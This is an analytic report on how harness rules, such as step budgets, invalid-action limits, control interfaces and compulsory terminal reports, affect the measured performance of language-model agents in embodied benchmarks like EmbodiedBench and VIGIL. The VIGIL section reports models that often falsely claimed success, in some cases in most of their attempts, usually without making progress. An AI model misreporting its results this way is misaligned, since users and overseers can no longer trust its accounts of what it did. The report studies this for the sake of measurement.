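# How step budgets, invalid-action limits and control interfaces affect the measured ability of language-model agents in embodied environments

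## How an embodied test runs and how its rules enter the score

An embodied agent perceives its surroundings and acts in them through a body, which may be a physical robot or a figure in a simulated house. For several years researchers have used large language models to decide what the body does next. Many of these models accept images as well as text and are called vision-language models. To test one, a researcher gives it an instruction such as "Put washed lettuce in the refrigerator", lets it act in a simulated kitchen, and checks at the end whether clean lettuce is in the refrigerator. Readers usually take the success rate over a few hundred such tasks as a measure of how well the model sees, plans and acts.

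The score also depends on rules that researchers choose. They cap the number of actions in each attempt, and often also the number of faulty commands allowed before the attempt ends. Because the model produces text, they must also define the commands that turn that text into movement. These choices vary widely between benchmarks and can change which model scores highest.

The *harness* is the software that carries out these choices. It passes observations to the model, reads its replies and enforces the limits. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as a model together with a harness, and divides the harness into six parts: observation, context, control loop, action, stored state and verification. By that definition, a score measures the model and harness together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing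 the Harness* (2026) complains that scores are published with the model's name but without a description of the harness.

### One attempt, from image to score

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes VIGIL, a household test that runs in AI2-THOR, a widely used simulator of home interiors. A task might be to turn on a lamp on the far side of a room. The harness sends the model the instruction, a list of permitted commands, one first-person colour image and up to 20 turns of the attempt so far, but no map or coordinates.

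The model must answer with exactly one object in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. To move forward, it might write `{"skill_name": "navigate", "arguments": {"mode": "forward", "magnitude": 2}}`. One reply from the model is a *decision round*. The harness reads the reply, checks that "navigate" is one of the four permitted skills, and passes the command to the simulator, which moves the body unless a chair blocks the path. One action sent to the environment is a *step*, and some benchmarks also count rejected actions as steps. The model then receives only the next image, so an unchanged view is its only sign that the path was blocked.

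When the lamp looks close enough, the model clicks on it by giving pixel coordinates and the intent "activate". If the lamp is more than 1.5 metres away, nothing happens. If it is nearer and the click lands, the lamp comes on, and the model should then send a *terminal report* with the status "success". A terminal report is the model's closing statement that the task is done, that it has failed, or that an object is in a certain state.

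Two other events can end the attempt. The model may use up its *step budget*, the maximum number of steps per attempt, or its invalid actions may exceed the *invalid-action limit*. In the second case, the harness stops the attempt and scores it as a failure. VIGIL's limits range from two to twelve depending on the type of task, while the EmbodiedBench benchmark (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a single limit of ten.

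*World-state completion*, which Chen and colleagues write as W, records only whether the environment is in the required state when the attempt ends. Their stricter measure, B, also requires a matching terminal report. A model that lights the lamp and then wanders without reporting until the budget runs out gets W = 1 and B = 0. Under the rules of Yang and colleagues, the same model would have succeeded because the attempt ends as soon as the goal state holds. For goals with several parts, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as successful only if every condition holds in the final state, so a model that washes the lettuce but leaves it on the counter gets no credit.

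EmbodiedBench also differs from VIGIL earlier in the loop. The model can reply with a plan of several actions, which the harness executes in order. If an action is invalid, the model has to plan again from the latest state. The model also gets a line of text after each action, with a possible reason if the action failed. Removing this feedback lowered the success rate of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by 10% on basic household tasks.

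One decision round can therefore produce several steps, and the difference between the two counts grows when models write programs. In *CaAP* (2026), a robot manipulation system, the model acts by writing blocks of code. A block that moves the robot uses one "action round" however many movement commands it contains, and a block that only inspects the scene uses none. A limit of 20 such rounds is therefore very different from a limit of 20 steps.

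Several limits usually apply at once. An agent in *Mind2Act World* (2026), another manipulation benchmark, has a budget of simulated physics steps, a budget of 150 decisions and a safety stop after six hours of real time. The limit that ends an attempt is the *binding limit*. A limit that no attempt reaches does not affect the score, unless the model is told about it and adjusts its pace.

Overlooking which limit ended an episode can lead to the wrong explanation of a result. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 as a robot controller, compared a default interface with one that let the model send several moves per decision. Scores were higher with the second interface, but most of the gain came from six episodes that had reached the 100-decision limit under the default one. The second interface helped mainly because it let the model make more moves within that limit.

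Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of medical software agents, give the loop a compact form that fits robots equally well. A harness has three procedures. C builds what the model sees, U executes the reply and updates the state, and T decides when to stop. As long as T(sₜ) = 0, the harness repeats:

cₜ = C(sₜ),  aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the current state, cₜ the context the model receives, aₜ its reply, oₜ the resulting observation, and π the model's probability distribution over replies. The model affects the run only through π. T includes the step budget and invalid-action limit, U includes the parser and its tolerance for formatting errors, and C includes the description of the permitted commands.

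### Three kinds of invalid action

"Invalid action" covers at least three different events, and the lettuce task can supply an example of each.

The first is unreadable output. The model writes that it will look for the lettuce first, puts its command in the middle of a paragraph, and omits a closing bracket, so the parser finds no command. VIGIL's prompt forbids added prose and multiple JSON objects for this reason.

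Suppose the model writes "wash the lettuce" in the correct format. The household part of EmbodiedBench has eight kinds of command (find, pick up, put down, open, close, turn on, turn off, slice), and washing is not among them. To wash the lettuce, the model has to put it in the sink and turn on the tap. "Wash the lettuce" is an unlisted command, meaning a well-formed command outside the permitted set.

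A refusal happens later, when the simulator rejects a command that is on the list. For example, if the model writes "pick up the lettuce" while holding a knife, the simulator rejects the command because the agent's hand is full.

These errors are evidence of different things. A tester can learn very little about household competence from unreadable output. A refusal often results from a real mistake about the world, such as failing to track what the model is holding or misjudging a distance. An unlisted command is harder to classify because the model identified what the task needs but failed to work within the menu. *Interface compliance*, the reliability with which a model produces actions that the interface accepts, combines all these errors unless the tester separates them.

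Benchmarks differ in which of these events count toward the invalid-action limit. Yang and colleagues describe refusals as invalid actions. Chen and colleagues count only protocol failures and malformed actions, and log blocked paths and out-of-reach attempts separately. For a model that formats its actions correctly but often runs into obstacles, a limit of ten may therefore be much stricter in Yang and colleagues' benchmark.

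The tests also differ in the consequences of an invalid reply. In *Mind2Act World*, a rejected action uses up one of the 150 decisions. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which tests scientific discovery rather than household work, accepts equivalent spellings of a command, with the stated aim of keeping interface conventions from affecting the measurement. A reply with no legal action uses up a turn, and the agent receives the reason and the correct form. Two such replies in a row end the episode. In the agent loop of *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a reply without a command ends the task immediately, even if the model was only thinking aloud.

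The most unusual rule is in *γ-Scape* (2026), a simulated world for mobile robots, where an action that violates the permitted action space or the joint limits voids the run. The testers record the run's success as unavailable and repeat it until they have three valid results for each system and task. An invalid action, which uses up one decision in *Mind2Act World*, therefore does not count against the success rate in *γ-Scape*. This protects the score from formatting accidents, but it could also inflate the score of a system whose invalid actions tend to occur in runs it would have failed anyway.

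### From joint angles to named skills

The *control interface* is the set of commands through which a model acts, together with their format and the feedback they return. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes thirteen interfaces to the same robot, which cover most of the range. The model can set target angles for the joints, shift or rotate the gripper by an amount it chooses, nudge the gripper by a fixed amount, give the gripper's absolute target position and orientation, mark a point in the camera image, or call a skill such as "pick" or "press". Each of these six kinds of command comes in two forms, making twelve interfaces. In one form, a reply contains at most one action per robot arm. In the other, the reply is a Python program with loops and conditions, which can check the scene partway through and adjust without another reply from the model. In the thirteenth interface,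 the model chooses for itself.

Other tests use both lower-level and higher-level controls than these. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models set motor torques directly, which is more basic than setting joint angles. They also had models steer a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that turns high-level commands into coordinated joint movements. Some benchmarks vary the level of control. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) has interfaces ranging from joint targets to a library of skills such as grasp, carry, push and slide.

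The interface determines how much an agent can do in one step. Yang and colleagues define a high-level action as a sequence of low-level ones, aʰ = [a₁, a₂, …, aₙ]. "Find a hand towel", for example, stands for a series of turns, scans and short moves. With named skills, the lettuce task takes about a dozen commands. With short moves and small rotations, crossing the kitchen alone might take that many. A budget of 30 steps is ample for the task with named skills but may be too few to finish it with low-level moves, so a step budget is hard to interpret without knowing the interface.

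Papers often call interfaces "native", but in more than one sense. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the agent's own basic movements (move ahead x metres, rotate left x degrees, tilt the view), all from a first-person image, and gives commands such as "teleport to the desk" as an example of a non-native setting. Chen and colleagues use it in much the same way for VIGIL. In this report, *native control* means control through an agent's own basic movements and first-person view, without privileged commands or helper planners.

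Huang and colleagues assembled a test called Embodied Agent Arena from 32 existing sources and one of their own. Here, "native capability" instead means the decisions a model makes through whatever interface each source supplied (a *source-native interface*), including its helper functions. This meaning can contradict that of Peng and colleagues. ALFRED, an older household benchmark, is not native in Peng and colleagues' comparison table, but Huang and colleagues run ALFRED tasks through an interface that is native by their own definition.

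Even the stricter meaning of "native" is imprecise. Peng et al. and Chen et al. both classify LoTa-Bench, a planning benchmark, as native and EmbodiedBench as not native, although the household part of EmbodiedBench took its skill types from LoTa-Bench's simulator. Native control is also still much higher-level than joint control. In VIGIL, a model clicks on an object with the intent "pick", and the simulator does the grasping.

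### When a rule becomes a confound

If a harsh rule, such as a tight step budget, lowers every model's score by the same ten points, the ranking and the gaps between models stay the same, and only claims about absolute ability become less accurate. If the rule lowers some models' scores more than others, it distorts the comparison. The rule is then a *confound*, a factor other than the ability of interest that affects the scores of different models differently.

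Bai and colleagues ran two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on the same simulated tasks with the same cameras. When each reply gave an absolute position for the gripper, the agents scored about the same, at 75.3% and 74.7%. When each reply could only move the gripper by a fixed amount, Claude Code fell to 45.3% and Codex stayed at 72.0%. A tester who had tried only the fixed-movement interface would have reported a gap of 27 points and might well have attributed it to ability.

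In the same experiment, objects in the simulator keep moving while the model generates its reply, so a model on a faster server would have had an advantage. The testers removed this confound by giving every reply a fixed delay of eight seconds. Whether that is right depends on the purpose of the test, since slow replies would also delay a real robot.

Wang and colleagues put the distinction into statistical form. They write the average score of model m under harness h in run σ as

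y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

where μ is the overall mean, αₘ the model's own effect, βₕ the effect that the harness has on all models alike, γₘₕ the interaction between the two, and ε the variation between runs. A harness rule that only shifts everyone equally lands in β. A confound shows up in γ. (The reverse inference needs some care: a rule that halves every score costs strong models more points than weak ones, so it also produces an interaction, though the ranking stays put.) With five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, β and γ together accounted for about a quarter of the variance.

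Model rankings sometimes change with the harness. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found ranking reversals between harnesses among 66 configurations, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports reversals within a single benchmark. Neither study involved robots or simulated homes, so they don't show how often a harness reorders models in embodied tests.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% required specific output formats, which can be difficult for models in their own right. They also warn that complex instructions can lower weaker models' scores disproportionately. They recommend testing format skills separately and allowing retries. An embodied harness imposes its format on every reply, so a model that gives 30 replies in an attempt has to follow the format 30 times.

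Leaving compliance in the score is defensible because a company choosing a model for a robot with a fixed command set cares how the two perform together, and it can't use a model that fails to produce valid commands. But the score then applies only to that robot and command set. It doesn't show by itself how well the model plans or how it would perform on a robot with other commands.

### A toy model of the invalid-action limit

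The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A task needs n valid actions. Each reply carries one action, which is invalid with probability p, independently of the others. The attempt ends when the number of invalid actions exceeds c. To finish, the agent has to produce its n-th valid action before its (c + 1)-th invalid one, which is the same as producing at least n valid actions in its first n + c replies:

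P(finish) = P(Binomial(n + c, 1 − p) ≥ n)

This holds as long as the step budget is at least n + c, so that it does not bind first.

Suppose a task takes eight actions and half of an agent's replies are invalid. If the test allows two invalid actions (c = 2), the agent needs at least eight valid actions out of ten, which has a probability of 56/1024, or 5%. If the test allows ten (c = 10), the agent needs at least eight out of eighteen, and the probability rises to 76%.

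Suppose agent A finds a correct plan for 60% of tasks and makes few interface errors (p = 0.02), while agent B finds a correct plan for 90% of tasks but makes many (p = 0.5). An attempt succeeds if the plan is correct and the agent carries it out to the end.

| Invalid-action limit c | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | under 1% |
| 2 | 60% | 5% |
| 5 | 60% | 26% |
| 8 | 60% | 54% |
| 9 | 60% | 62% |
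| 10 | 60% | 68% |

When the limit c is 2, agent A leads agent B by 60% to 5%. When c is 10, B leads by 68% to 60%. The ranking reverses between c = 8 and c = 9, although the agents are the same throughout. Applying Wang and colleagues' decomposition to the rows for c = 2 and c = 10 gives an effect of ±12 points for the model, ±16 for the limit and ±16 for the interaction between them.

An error rate of one half is extreme, but lower rates also matter in longer tasks. In a task of twenty actions with an error rate of 20%, agent B scores 14% at c = 2 and 88% at c = 10, while agent A stays close to 60% at both.

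The step budget can cancel the effect of a higher invalid-action limit. In the eight-action task with c = 10, if rejected actions count as steps and the budget is 15, agent B needs eight valid actions out of fifteen. This happens exactly half the time, so agent B scores 45% and agent A is ahead again. The step budget is now the binding limit, so raising the invalid-action limit further would have no effect.

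The weakest assumption is independence, because models repeat themselves. Yang and colleagues report that a model which wrongly believes the task is complete tends to keep returning empty plans. Chen and colleagues logged retries and found that one model, Qwen3.6-27B, averaged 3.56 per attempt without feedback, but 0.65 with feedback on whether an object was too far away or a path was blocked. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.01 in both conditions. The tendency to repeat therefore varies between models, and for some it depends heavily on feedback.

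The limit's effect depends on whether an agent repeats its errors. A version of agent B might make no errors on half the tasks and, on the other half, repeat one invalid command until the harness stops it. It would finish half its attempts whatever the limit, so it would score 45% at both c = 2 and c = 10 and never overtake agent A. A version that corrected itself after the first rejection would finish nearly all its attempts even at c = 2.

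The toy model also treats planning and compliance as separate abilities. This is reasonable for formatting errors such as a missing bracket, but much less so for actions the environment refuses, because an agent that has lost track of the room will both plan badly and have actions rejected. To tell which version of agent B they are testing, testers need to know the order and kind of its rejected actions within each attempt, as well as their number.

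## EmbodiedBench: one limit of ten invalid actions for every task

EmbodiedBench, which Yang and colleagues released in 2025, applies the same invalid-action limit to all 1,128 of its tasks, which span four very different environments. Two of the environments use high-level commands. EB-ALFRED, the household test with the lettuce task, has 171 to 298 possible commands, depending on the objects in the room. EB-Habitat has 70 commands for moving things around a home. Its robot can travel only to furniture and other places that hold objects, so finding a toy may take several trips.

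The other two environments use low-level commands. In EB-Navigation, the model must approach a named object by moving a quarter of a metre at a time, turning by 90 degrees and tilting the camera. In EB-Manipulation, it controls a robot arm with seven whole numbers per action, which set the gripper's target position, its orientation and whether it is open or closed. A motion planner computes the path, and the harness supplies the coordinates of the objects on the table.

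| Environment | Tasks | Step budget | Examples of invalid actions | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | 30 | picking something up with a full hand, opening an open fridge | 67.7% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| EB-Habitat | 300 | 30 | placing an object while holding nothing | 68.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| EB-Navigation | 300 | 20 | walking into an obstacle | 57.7% (GPT-4o) |
| EB-Manipulation | 228 | 15 | a number out of range, a target with no valid path | 28.9% (GPT-4o) |

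In their appendix, Yang and colleagues list 30 steps for "EB-ALFRED and EB-Navigation" and then 20 steps for EB-Navigation. The first mention of EB-Navigation must be a mistake for EB-Habitat, since the main text includes EB-Habitat in the high-level tasks, which get 30 steps. The conference version has the same mistake.

### What ends an attempt

An attempt ends when the model succeeds or uses up its step budget. The harness also stops an attempt at the eleventh invalid action, or when the model returns an empty plan. Some rule for empty plans is hard to avoid, because they contain no actions and a model that kept returning them would never use up its step budget.

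Yang and colleagues say both rules are meant to save computation. They also interpret an eleventh invalid action as a sign that the model doesn't understand what it is doing. That is plausible for a model stuck in a loop, but less so for one that is heading to the right place and collides with furniture eleven times along the way.

What counts as invalid depends on the environment. In EB-ALFRED, "find" is valid whenever the object exists somewhere in the scene, so a model can search aimlessly until its steps run out without making an invalid action. In EB-Navigation, every collision counts as an invalid action, so searching is risky. The opening prompt there includes advice not to "overly focus on correcting invalid actions" if the model can still get closer to the target, but omits that an eleventh invalid action will end the attempt.

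It is less clear whether unreadable output counts toward the ten, because Yang and colleagues report formatting errors in a separate table and their definition of the limit is ambiguous on this point. Counting these errors would make a large difference for some models. InternVL2.5-8B averaged 8.04 per attempt in EB-ALFRED, which would have used up most of its allowance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.54 in EB-ALFRED and none in EB-Habitat, while GPT-4o made about two in total across 300 EB-ALFRED attempts. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models make fewer formatting errors, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet made hundreds in EB-ALFRED and still had one of the highest scores there.

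An invalid action almost certainly uses up a step as well. A sample feedback message from Yang and colleagues lists two completed steps and marks the last action as invalid. They also define environment steps as interactions with the environment, and a refused command is still an interaction. After an invalid action, the harness also discards the rest of the plan, so each plan of up to 20 actions can contribute at most one invalid action.

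### The same number in ALFRED

The limit has a precedent in *ALFRED* (2019), the benchmark that supplied EB-ALFRED's tasks. *ALFRED* ended an episode after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions. An action failed if the agent bumped into a wall or tried something impossible with an object, such as picking up a counter top. Yang and colleagues don't credit *ALFRED* for their rule, but they may well have borrowed it, since the number and the wording ("more than 10") are the same.

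The limit of ten allows a higher error rate in its new setting because episodes are shorter. Ten failures in 1,000 steps is an error rate of 1%, whereas ten in 30 is a third and ten in 15 is two thirds. The kinds of error have also changed. An agent in EB-ALFRED can't bump into walls, because the simulator handles all the walking inside the "find" action.

The two benchmarks' limits also serve different purposes. ALFRED's were meant to "encourage efficiency and reliability", so avoiding failed actions is part of what the test measures, and an agent that would have finished only after an eleventh failure should fail. If a limit is meant only to save computation, failing that agent is a measurement error.

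### Ten errors in thirty steps and in fifteen

If a task needs n valid actions and the step budget is H, an agent can take up to H − n invalid actions and still finish. A limit of ten invalid actions can therefore turn a success into a failure only in tasks that need fewer than H − 10 valid actions. The limit saves the most steps, H − 11, when an agent's first eleven actions are all invalid.

| Environment | Step budget | The limit can cost a success only if the task needs | Most steps saved |
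|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED, EB-Habitat | 30 | fewer than 20 valid actions | 19 |
| EB-Navigation | 20 | fewer than 10 | 9 |
| EB-Manipulation | 15 | fewer than 5 | 4 |

The invalid-action limit can matter in many household tasks, since EB-ALFRED's basic tasks have reference solutions of fewer than 15 steps. In EB-Manipulation, it can matter only in very short tasks, such as a worked example in which the model has to put a star into a container with just two gripper positions. In longer tasks, the step budget runs out first. For example, the limit had no effect on the toy model's eight-action task, which had a budget of 15 steps.

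A single limit of ten is therefore a real constraint in the household environments and close to irrelevant for the robot arm.

### How many attempts the rules ended

EmbodiedBench does not report how many attempts each rule ended. Its error analysis covers only GPT-4o, with ten failed attempts from each task category, making 60 from EB-ALFRED and 50 from EB-Manipulation. In EB-ALFRED, it attributes 22% of errors to invalid actions, almost as many as to missing steps (23%). Another 17% were failures to notice earlier mistakes, and 13% were cases where the model wrongly decided that it had finished. In EB-Manipulation, only 1% of errors were invalid actions. The most common errors were inaccurate actions (42%), in which the arm made a permitted movement to the wrong place.

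These percentages can't be shares of attempts, because 1% of 50 attempts would be half an attempt. Such an analysis may not distinguish an attempt with one invalid action from an attempt that ended on its eleventh invalid action.

Qwen2-VL-72B failed 66.3% of the EB-ALFRED tasks, yet Yang and colleagues report an average of only 13.7 steps per attempt. With that average, at most 46% of attempts can have lasted 30 steps (13.7 ÷ 30), even if the others took none. So at least a fifth of this model's attempts were failures that one of the two extra rules cut short. The averages don't show which rule it was.

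The robot arm tasks show the opposite pattern. GPT-4o-mini failed 95% of the EB-Manipulation tasks and averaged 14.7 of 15 possible steps, so nearly all its failures must have run to the step budget or very close to it. It also averaged 3.4 plans per attempt, well below the minimum of eleven an agent needs to exceed the limit of ten invalid actions.

Results on EB-Navigation are harder to interpret. InternVL2.5-78B averaged 13.2 plans per attempt, enough to reach the limit if most of them ended in a collision. A version of the same model with extra training averaged 6.2 plans over a similar number of steps and scored 47.0%, compared with 30.7% for the original. The original may have collided with more objects, or it may have produced shorter plans.

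### From the 2025 scores to a test with tools

The best scores of 2025 belong to models that are now several generations old, but they suggest that success in the household test, EB-ALFRED, depended a good deal on working within a set of written commands. GPT-4o scored 58.0% there without images and 56.3% with them. Removing the worked examples from the prompt lowered success rates on the basic tasks to around 40%. In EB-Navigation, where the model has to judge distances, removing the images cut GPT-4o's score from 57.7% to 17.4%.

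More recently, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the interface in *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, giving eight models access to more than 100 helper programs for tasks such as recognising objects and planning. Average success rates rose by 31 percentage points in EB-ALFRED, 36 in EB-Navigation, 14 in EB-Habitat and 7 in EB-Manipulation. The tools also narrowed the gap between models in EB-Navigation, where scores ranged from 35% to 62% without tools and from 80% to 85% with them.

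Even the scores without tools differ from those of 2025. In EB-ALFRED, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 67.7% to 56.3% in Yang and colleagues' tests, and by 82% to 48% in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The gap tripled, although the benchmark and the model names were the same. Claude's rise of 14 points is too large for chance on 300 tasks, so the set-up or the model version probably changed.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the failures by how the model used its tools. Failing to call a needed tool accounted for 36% of error cases in EB-Navigation and 45% in EB-Manipulation. In the two household environments, the most common error was calling a tool and then ignoring its output (47% in EB-ALFRED and 43% in EB-Habitat). Invalid calls and wrong tool choices were mostly minor, except in EB-Habitat, where the rates were 17.0% for Qwen3.5-35B and 20.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

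In a separate test of tool use, all eight models wrote valid calls 94% to 96% of the time. They differed far more in how often they chose the right next action after seeing the tool's output, from 4% to 74%.

This is good evidence that syntax is no longer the main obstacle, but it doesn't show that invalid actions have become rare. A tool call goes to a helper program, whereas an invalid action, as Yang and colleagues use the term, is usually a command that the simulator refuses. Zhou and colleagues' five categories don't include refused commands. A model that skips a tool for locating objects might then walk into a table, and the analysis would record only the missed tool call.

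Tools brought almost no improvement in the long household tasks, but this result needs caution because each of the eight models had exactly the same score in EB-Habitat with and without them. A tight step budget could hold scores down, but Claude 4.6 reached 92% on the long tasks in EB-ALFRED. The eight exact ties seem more likely to come from models not calling the tools, or from the same runs being used for both conditions, than from a ceiling on scores.

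### What early stopping saves and what it hides

A limit is easiest to justify when a model is stuck. *SkillDAG* (2026) analyzes the failures of MiniMax-M2.7 in ALFWorld, a text version of ALFRED, where the model had a budget of 30 steps and a set of written skills. Of 46 failures in 140 attempts, 32 were loops in which the model kept trying actions that had no effect, most often with an object in another room. Stopping those attempts early would have saved many model calls. The saving per step can be especially large in EmbodiedBench, because the model has to plan again after each invalid action.

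But those 32 cases come from attempts that failed anyway. To find out how many successes the limit prevents, a tester has to count the successful attempts that contain more than ten invalid actions. EmbodiedBench can't provide that count because its harness stops every such attempt before it can succeed. Testers could get it by running even a small sample of tasks without the limit.

Testers can also limit the resources an attempt uses without counting errors. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, caps each attempt at 80 model calls, 900 control steps and a fixed amount of money. Its list of ways an attempt can end includes no invalid-action limit. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests agents on power grids, sets limits of ten manoeuvres and 40 minutes, and gives the same reason for them as Yang and colleagues give for theirs. Under rules like these, the only penalty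 for an error is the time and calls it uses up.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose software agents, ends an attempt early when it detects a loop of repeated identical actions or errors. This rule would not stop an agent that makes eleven different mistakes and learns from each. The harness also records exactly one reason why each attempt ended. Doing so takes almost no effort, and for EmbodiedBench it would have provided a count in place of the estimates above.

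Yang and colleagues warn that a low step count doesn't always mean good planning, because invalid actions and empty plans can end an attempt early. Yet in a public competition on EB-ALFRED and EB-Navigation, the organisers broke ties in favour of the team with fewer average steps (EmbodiedBench, 2026). An agent that gives up early with an empty plan could therefore beat one that has the same success rate but keeps trying. Teams could also rewrite the software that reads the model's replies, though not the environment or the scoring code, so some could reduce their invalid actions without improving the model.

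## VIGIL: native control, small invalid-action limits and excluded models

VIGIL, which Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, sets a separate step budget and invalid-action limit for each kind of task. They tested 20 models in their main comparison and eight more in an appendix. For those eight, they report how often the invalid-action limit ended an attempt. The limit ended 98.8% of attempts by Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model.

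### Eight task families and their limits

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 125 in each of eight families. Four families test one skill each, and the other four combine skills. A language model drafted the tasks, the simulator checked that each was solvable, and a person reviewed a sample. The set is fixed, so every model starts each task from the same spot and faces the same success condition.

| Task family | What the model has to do before reporting | Step budget | Invalid-action limit |
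|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel grounding | click on a named object in view | 5 | 3 |
| Distance approach | get within 1.5 metres of an object | 12 | 4 |
| View search | find an object that is out of view | 20 | 6 |
| State verification | see whether an object is on or off, open or closed | 5 | 2 |
| Approach and interact | reach an object and, for example, open it | 25 | 8 |
| Search and interact | the same, with the object out of view at first | 35 | 10 |
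| Sequential manipulation | open, pick up and place things in order | 30 | 10 |
| Constraint resolving | deal with an obstacle first, then interact | 40 | 12 |

These limits are lower than EmbodiedBench's ten, but most of the step budgets are short too. In six of the eight families, the limit is 29% to 33% of the step budget, about the same proportion as EB-ALFRED's limit of ten in a 30-step budget.

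As with EmbodiedBench, an invalid-action limit of c can turn a success into a failure only if the task needs fewer than H − c valid actions, where H is the step budget. With H = 5 and c = 3, the limit doesn't affect successes in pixel grounding, which takes two valid actions, a click and a report. State verification can take just one. A model that sends three unreadable replies and then the right answer would succeed within the five-step budget, but the limit stops it after the third reply.

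Collisions don't count toward VIGIL's limits, which matters a lot for some models. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, hit obstacles an average of 11.94 times per attempt, which would be enough to end the attempt in EB-Navigation.

The parser also accepts slightly more than the prompt suggests. The prompt lists four skills (move, tilt the view, click on a pixel, report) and forbids invented synonyms, but for clicks the harness converts common variants into the official terms, so "open" works as well as "open_access".

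### Completing a task and reporting it

W covers only the final state of the room, while B also makes a correct terminal report compulsory. If R is 1 when the model has sent a report that matches the hidden state and 0 otherwise, then

B = W × R

The harness never sends a report on the model's behalf, so an attempt ended by the step budget or the invalid-action limit has R = 0 and B = 0, whatever the state of the room. A model's B therefore can't exceed the share of attempts in which it reports. That share was 81.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the comparison, and 28.3% for InternVL3.5-38B.

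If a model correctly reports "fail", W and B are both 0, so it scores no better than by making no report. GPT-5.4 made a report in 89.5% of its attempts. Successes accounted for 24.7% of attempts and false reports for 54.0%. The remaining reports, about 11% of attempts, must be mostly honest reports of failure, which a user would surely prefer to false claims.

The report rule changes the ranking a good deal. InternVL3.5-38B ranks sixth of 20 models on W but seventeenth on B. It completed almost as many tasks as the commercial model Doubao-Seed-1.8 (39.9% against 40.4%), but scored 17.4% on B, compared with Doubao's 37.1%. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-32B beats the "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it replies, by 39.2% to 30.7% on W but trails it by 18.9% to 26.4% on B.

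InternVL3.5-38B completed 399 tasks but sent no report in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, sent a report in 92.3% of attempts, and 69.9% of all its attempts ended in a false report. Across the ten models Chen and colleagues studied most closely, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the model had made no measurable progress on the task.

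### What the compulsory report costs

To estimate the effect of the reports, Chen and colleagues recalculated B for the recorded attempts of those ten models, with a report of "success" at the end of each attempt and everything else unchanged. InternVL3.5-38B rose from 17.4% to 29.1% and Qwen3-VL-32B from 18.9% to 28.9%. The other eight models scored lower than with their own reports, including Claude Sonnet 4, which fell to 16.0%, and GPT-5.4, which fell to 17.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the problem for such models is mismatched reports rather than missing ones.

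That conclusion may be right, but the falling scores don't support it. In state verification, the correct report is always a state such as "open", never "success", so the forced report fails every task in that family. In the other seven families it makes B equal to W, which can't lower any model's score, so the falls come entirely from state verification.

The per-family results allow a fairer comparison. Without state verification, the remaining seven families contribute the following to each model's overall score:

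| Model | With its own reports | With "success" forced |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 10.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.5 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 | 16.0 |

The compulsory report thus lowered the scores of Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B by 16 to 19 points. It had very little effect on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4, because they left only 1.4% and 6.0% of their completed tasks unreported, compared with 42.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B and about half for InternVL3.5-38B. The frequency with which GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 falsely claimed success is better evidence that they have trouble with reports. The forced report is also only a bookkeeping exercise, so it can't show that a model would have stopped at the right moment.

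Some of this loss persists with a newer model. *Inhabitant* (2026) describes an agent, run with Claude Opus 5.5, that makes a virtual human carry out tasks in a scene. Normally the harness checks after every try whether the task is solved and reports the result to the agent. Without that check, the agent had to decide for itself when to stop, and its success rate fell from 95% to 85%. The rate fell from 85% to 70% when the agent had only images, without measurements of the body and the scene. The percentages imply a set of 20 tasks, so the drops amount to two and three tasks. On the full set of 75 tasks without the check, the agent succeeded 86.7% of the time, and nine in ten of the attempts it chose to end were successful.

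### A permitted report that could not score

In state verification, RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model trained for robotics, had a W of 94.4% but a B of zero. It kept the microwave in view but reported "success" or "fail" instead of "open" or "closed".

The prompt explicitly requires the observed state in this case instead of success or failure, so the model failed to follow an instruction. But both of its answers are on the list of permitted report statuses, so the harness accepted them as valid actions, and a count of invalid actions would not reveal the mistake. The parser also cannot repair it as it repairs "open_access", because "success" does not indicate whether the microwave is open.

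This habit accounts for 11.8 of the 12.8 points between the model's overall W (27.4%) and B (14.6%). In pixel grounding, where "success" is the right word, the model correctly reported every task it completed, so its W and B were both 78.4%. If it had used the required labels but chosen between them at random, its overall B would have been about 20.5%, moving it from nineteenth place to fourteenth. If every label had been right, it would have scored 26.4% and tied for seventh. The benchmark's scores don't separate these possibilities, so the zero doesn't show whether the model can tell an open door from a closed one.

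### Models that rarely got as far as a report

RoboBrain2.5-4B stayed in the main comparison, but Chen and colleagues moved Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3.5-2B and Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct to the appendix because the invalid-action limit, missing reports or a B of zero dominated those models' results. The appendix also lists five variants that differ in size or in whether the model thinks before replying.

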